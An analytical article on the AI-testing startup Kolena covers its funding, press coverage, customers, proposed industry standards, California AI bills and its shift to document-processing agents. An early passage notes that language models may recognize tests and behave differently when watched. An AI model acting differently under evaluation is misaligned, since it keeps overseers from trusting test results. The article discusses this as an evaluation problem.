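Elgendy had good reason to emphasize agents, because an agent may take many steps and small error rates add up. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes about 82% of its tasks. Some agents can notice and correct mistakes, which would raise that figure, but engineers have to run the whole task to find out by how much. This fits Kolena's earlier argument for end-to-end tests.

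The first half of the prediction looks weaker. Many agents are built around language models, so the two kinds of evaluation are hard to separate. A provider can test general abilities, but it doesn't know which scenarios matter to a particular hospital or trucking company. Elgendy's own case for scenario testing depends on the difference between general abilities and performance in those scenarios.

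Providers had not solved the problem by late 2026 either. Questions from public tests can leak into a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory more than ability. A customer can reduce this risk by writing new tests and keeping them private. Language models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Private tests don't solve this, because a model can recognize an artificial situation it has never seen. Engineers can make the tests more like real work and compare the results with records of what the model does in use.

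## How was Kolena funded, and what does it sell now?

Kolena raised $21 million to sell software for testing models. By early 2026 it was selling AI agents that read leases, insurance records and bank documents, and its website's index no longer listed a product for testing models. Elgendy says customers asked for the change.

### The investors

The venture capital firm SignalFire led Kolena's first funding round, a $6 million seed round. On September 26, 2023, Kolena announced a $15 million Series A, the usual next stage. Lobby Capital led that round, and SignalFire, Bloomberg Beta, 11.2 Capital and Zero Prime Ventures also took part.

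SignalFire's *Kolena and why we need industrial-strength tools for AI testing* (2023) gives the argument for investing. Companies used to train their own models, but now they can license a foundation model, a large general model that a provider has already trained. They then have to choose one and check that it works for their purpose. SignalFire also claimed that Kolena had no competitors at the time of the seed round, and that customers wanted the product before anyone had built it.

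Elgendy describes a harder sale than SignalFire does. In MLOps Community's *What is AI Quality?* (2024), a podcast for engineers who run machine learning systems, he said that data scientists who heard his pitch always replied that they already "have something", and Kolena had to persuade them that their tests weren't good enough. He also said that his own doubts about demand disappeared within weeks of talking to customers, so both accounts may be true, but SignalFire's leaves out the data scientists' resistance.

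There is no sign of a funding round after the $15 million one. Elgendy told Silicon Republic in 2024 that Kolena wasn't looking for more money, and Extruct AI's *Kolena Analysis*, an automated company profile, still listed that round as the latest in 2026. The profile omits the seed round, though, so it could omit others. Kolena's *We Make AI That Delivers Real Value* lists DNX Ventures as an investor, but the 2023 reports don't. DNX may have joined later or been one of the unnamed "others" in the original announcement. SignalFire still listed Kolena as a current investment in mid-2026.

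### The press coverage

Reports of the Series A stayed close to the company's own wording. In its press release, Kolena (2023) promised to end "time-consuming experimentation-based testing". SiliconANGLE's *AI and machine learning model testing startup Kolena raises $15M* (2023) uses the same phrase in a nearly identical sentence. FinSMEs, a site that reports on start-up funding, used the same words and order as *Kolena Announces $15M Series A to Revolutionize AI Testing*, a notice from Kolena's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, to list the kinds of model Kolena could test. Both SiliconANGLE and FinSMEs wrote of "highly specific test cases" drawn from a customer's data sets. Noah Long's report for Pulse 2.0 (2023) has "data rapidly sets" in place of "data sets".

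SiliconANGLE put "fine-grained", Kolena's term for testing by scenario, in quotation marks, but it named no customers and quoted nobody who had used the product. The only person it quoted was Eric Carlborg, the founder of Lobby Capital, who said unpredictable models were holding back the adoption of AI. Elgendy made much the same point to Silicon Republic, calling trust the "most formidable barrier" to adoption. This is plausible, but both men stood to gain if companies believed it.

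Lobby Capital also interviewed Elgendy on its own podcast, in The Fabric's *Mohamed Elgendy, Co-Founder & CEO of Kolena* (2024). The coverage is good evidence of who invested and how much, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the product worked.

### The customers

Elgendy told Cerebral Valley in 2024 that Kolena's customers included John Deere, which was building autonomous tractors, and Kodiak Robotics and Mercedes, which were working on autonomous trucks. He also named Plus One Robotics, Rad AI and the audio transcription company AssemblyAI. He told Silicon Republic that Kolena worked with government organizations and European standards institutes too, but didn't name them.

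Most of these companies make products whose failures could injure someone, so they are a sensible market for careful testing, though a limited one. Elgendy called them "mission-critical" and said Kolena had nothing yet for academic researchers or for small corporate teams that weren't building a product.

Elgendy provided the list and didn't say how widely each company used the software. Kodiak's director of autonomy and an AssemblyAI employee spoke at a conference Kolena helped organize in June 2024, which at least suggests that those two relationships were real.

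### Elgendy's plan for industry standards

In the MLOps Community interview, Elgendy recalled Andrew Shi telling colleagues that Kolena was giving its customers testing but not quality. Elgendy thinks what score is good enough depends on the application. A one-dollar pen can be good enough for its price even if a hundred-dollar pen isn't, and a chatbot for video game fans can give vague answers that would be unacceptable from a bank's chatbot.

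He proposed "gold standards" that a team would look up by technology, then industry, then application. Each would contain:

- **Requirements and risks.** A bank may need its chatbot to answer customers' questions without giving financial advice.
- **Test methods.** Checking for leaks of personal data takes a different test from checking whether answers are correct.
- **Metrics.** These could include accuracy or response time.
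- **Acceptable limits.** A customer service bot might be allowed five to seven seconds to answer, while software running on a device might need to respond within half a second.

Elgendy's example of a missing requirement was Google's Gemini, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders. Google wanted the pictures to show people of varied race and gender, and the inaccurate ones would have scored well on a test of diversity alone. Elgendy thought the test cases should also have included historical questions, where accuracy has to come first.

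Elgendy told Silicon Republic that regulators and lawmakers couldn't keep pace with AI, so companies in the industry should write the standards and keep updating them. He followed the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and hoped that industry standards would give regulators something practical to enforce. He wanted to involve the companies that build AI, the regulators, and the companies that sell tools for meeting the standards, a group that included Kolena.

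The work was to begin on June 25, 2024, at the AI Quality Conference in San Francisco, which Kolena organized with MLOps Community. Elgendy described a nine-month program in which working groups would spend three months choosing what to cover, three defining risks and acceptable scores, and three working on tools and procedures. They would start with robotics, including self-driving vehicles, and with generative AI in online shopping and finance.

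MLOps Community's *AI Quality Conference* lists speakers from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Bank of America, as well as investors from Lobby Capital and Bloomberg Beta. Elgendy had said that a government panel would include representatives from NIST, the Defense Department and the White House. The only public official on the list is Scott Wiener, a California state senator.

Demetrios Brinkmann, who hosted the podcast and helped organize the conference, asked how the project would avoid becoming yet another standard that nobody follows. Elgendy replied that agreeing on the format would be progress, since people could then argue about specific metrics and limits. That is a fair answer, but agreeing on the limits is the hard part, because two companies can use the same format and still disagree about how many pedestrians a truck may fail to detect.

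The program should have finished around March 2025. A 2026 index of Kolena's website lists no gold standards, although the working groups could have published them elsewhere.

### The case for independent or legal standards

Elgendy gave a good argument for outside control when Brinkmann asked him about model cards, the documents in which developers report how their models perform. He complained that each developer chose its own test data, metrics and risks. A common format would make the cards easier to compare, but much of the problem would remain if developers also decided what the format requires and whether they have met it. Toolmakers have an interest too, because a standard that requires hundreds of test cases helps sell software for managing them.

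Also, the people at risk often aren't the customers. A trucking company can decline to buy a system it distrusts, but other drivers on the highway have no such choice. And a voluntary standard gives an advantage to any company that saves money by ignoring it.

Wiener sponsored SB 1047, the California bill Elgendy mentioned to Silicon Republic. It would have required developers to certify, before training a very large model, that they had dealt with the risk of "critical harms", and auditors could have checked the certificate. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that some people wanted regulation for safety while others feared it would stifle innovation. A letter defending the bill, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), called safety and innovation complementary.

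Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he objected that it selected models by the computing power behind them, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection is close to Elgendy's view that quality depends on the application. Governments can regulate by application too, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for medical AI, so this view doesn't imply that industry should write the rules.

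Newsom then appointed a working group, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release, it would turn AI companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all of them faced the same obligations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto. Both bills dealt with the largest models, so neither would have required a test for a gun in an empty bin. Lawmakers were slow by the standards of AI, but less so compared with a nine-month industry program that has no published standard on Kolena's site.

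### From testing models to reading documents

After the conference, Kolena introduced Restructured, a tool that lets office workers ask questions about large collections of contracts, emails, scans and recordings. Elgendy explained it in Cerebral Valley's *Kolena Introduces AI-agents for Document Analysis and Understanding*. The software turns the meaning of each passage into a list of numbers, finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question, extracts the relevant facts in structured form, and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

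Elgendy presented this as a replacement for retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model. The two have a lot in common, and the main difference seems to be the extraction step, which matters for some questions. If a landlord asks for the total rent due under 400 leases, a model that receives only the ten most relevant passages can't work it out, but software that first puts the rent from every lease into a table can add up the column.

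The first users were mainly law firms, consultancies, financial institutions and insurers. Elgendy said a leading law firm had cut the time it spent on case discovery, the search for relevant evidence, by more than 60%. He didn't name the firm or say whether it had missed any documents.

By March 2025, Kolena was offering property managers AI agents for tasks such as checking leases, according to its *Automate tedious workflows*. Older posts on Kolena's *The AI for Business Blog* discuss testing language models and measuring how GPT-4 had become worse at some tasks. Later posts explain how to process invoices and then leases, and more recent ones define the property law term "fee simple absolute". The 2026 products also check rent rolls, which list a building's tenants and their rents, and loss runs, which record past claims on an insurance policy. Kolena's *AI for Real Estate Workflows*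 quotes a lawyer at Essential Properties Realty Trust, a property investment company, who said reviews that once took weeks now took hours.

Kolena also advertised 99.9% accuracy to property firms in 2026, "validated across tens of thousands of documents". This is an aggregate metric of the kind Elgendy used to criticize. The advertisement doesn't specify whether the rate applies to whole documents or to single facts. If it applies to facts, and a lease summary contains 50 facts, about one summary in 20 will contain an error, assuming that errors are independent. A customer would also want to know whether the errors were concentrated in, for example, handwritten amendments or clauses that raise the rent, and Kolena's own method would show this.

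### Why Kolena changed its product

Elgendy says the idea came from the conference, where developers and business leaders repeatedly asked whether Kolena could offer its "data quality capabilities" to employees without technical training. He also says that 80% of companies' data is in documents, emails and other forms that are hard to search.

Elgendy's explanation is believable but incomplete. He says people asked for help with the quality of their data, but Kolena built a product that does their paperwork. The skills overlap, since a company that has spent years studying how models fail should be better at building reliable ones, but this is a different business with different customers.

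Other reasons can only be inferred. Elgendy predicted that model providers would take care of evaluation, and if he believed that, he had good reason to find something else to sell. Far more companies handle leases and insurance claims than build autonomous tractors. The new product is probably also easier to sell, because a property manager can see the value of saving a week of work without first being persuaded that existing tests are inadequate.

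Money may have mattered too. Kolena had 42 or 43 employees in 2024. Assuming each cost $200,000 a year, the annual payroll would have been about $8.5 million, and the Series A would have covered it for less than two years. Revenue would have made the money last longer, but Kolena hasn't published its revenue.

### Is the testing platform still for sale?

Kolena appears to have stopped promoting its testing platform, but it may still supply it. The platform's page, *Quality Platform for Trustworthy AI*, was online in April 2025, after the property agents had gone on sale. The manual, including *Core Concepts*, was still available in January 2026. But the 2026 website index lists only document products, and the only testing among them is checking whether banks comply with consumer rules.

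Extruct AI's profile lists "AI Quality for Vision Systems" among Kolena's 2026 products, but automated profiles often keep old information, so the listing doesn't settle whether Kolena still sells it. A manual doesn't settle it either, because it can stay online for existing customers long after a company stops seeking new ones. In February 2026, Kolena still called itself "the leader in AI quality" on a page selling agents that automate office work.
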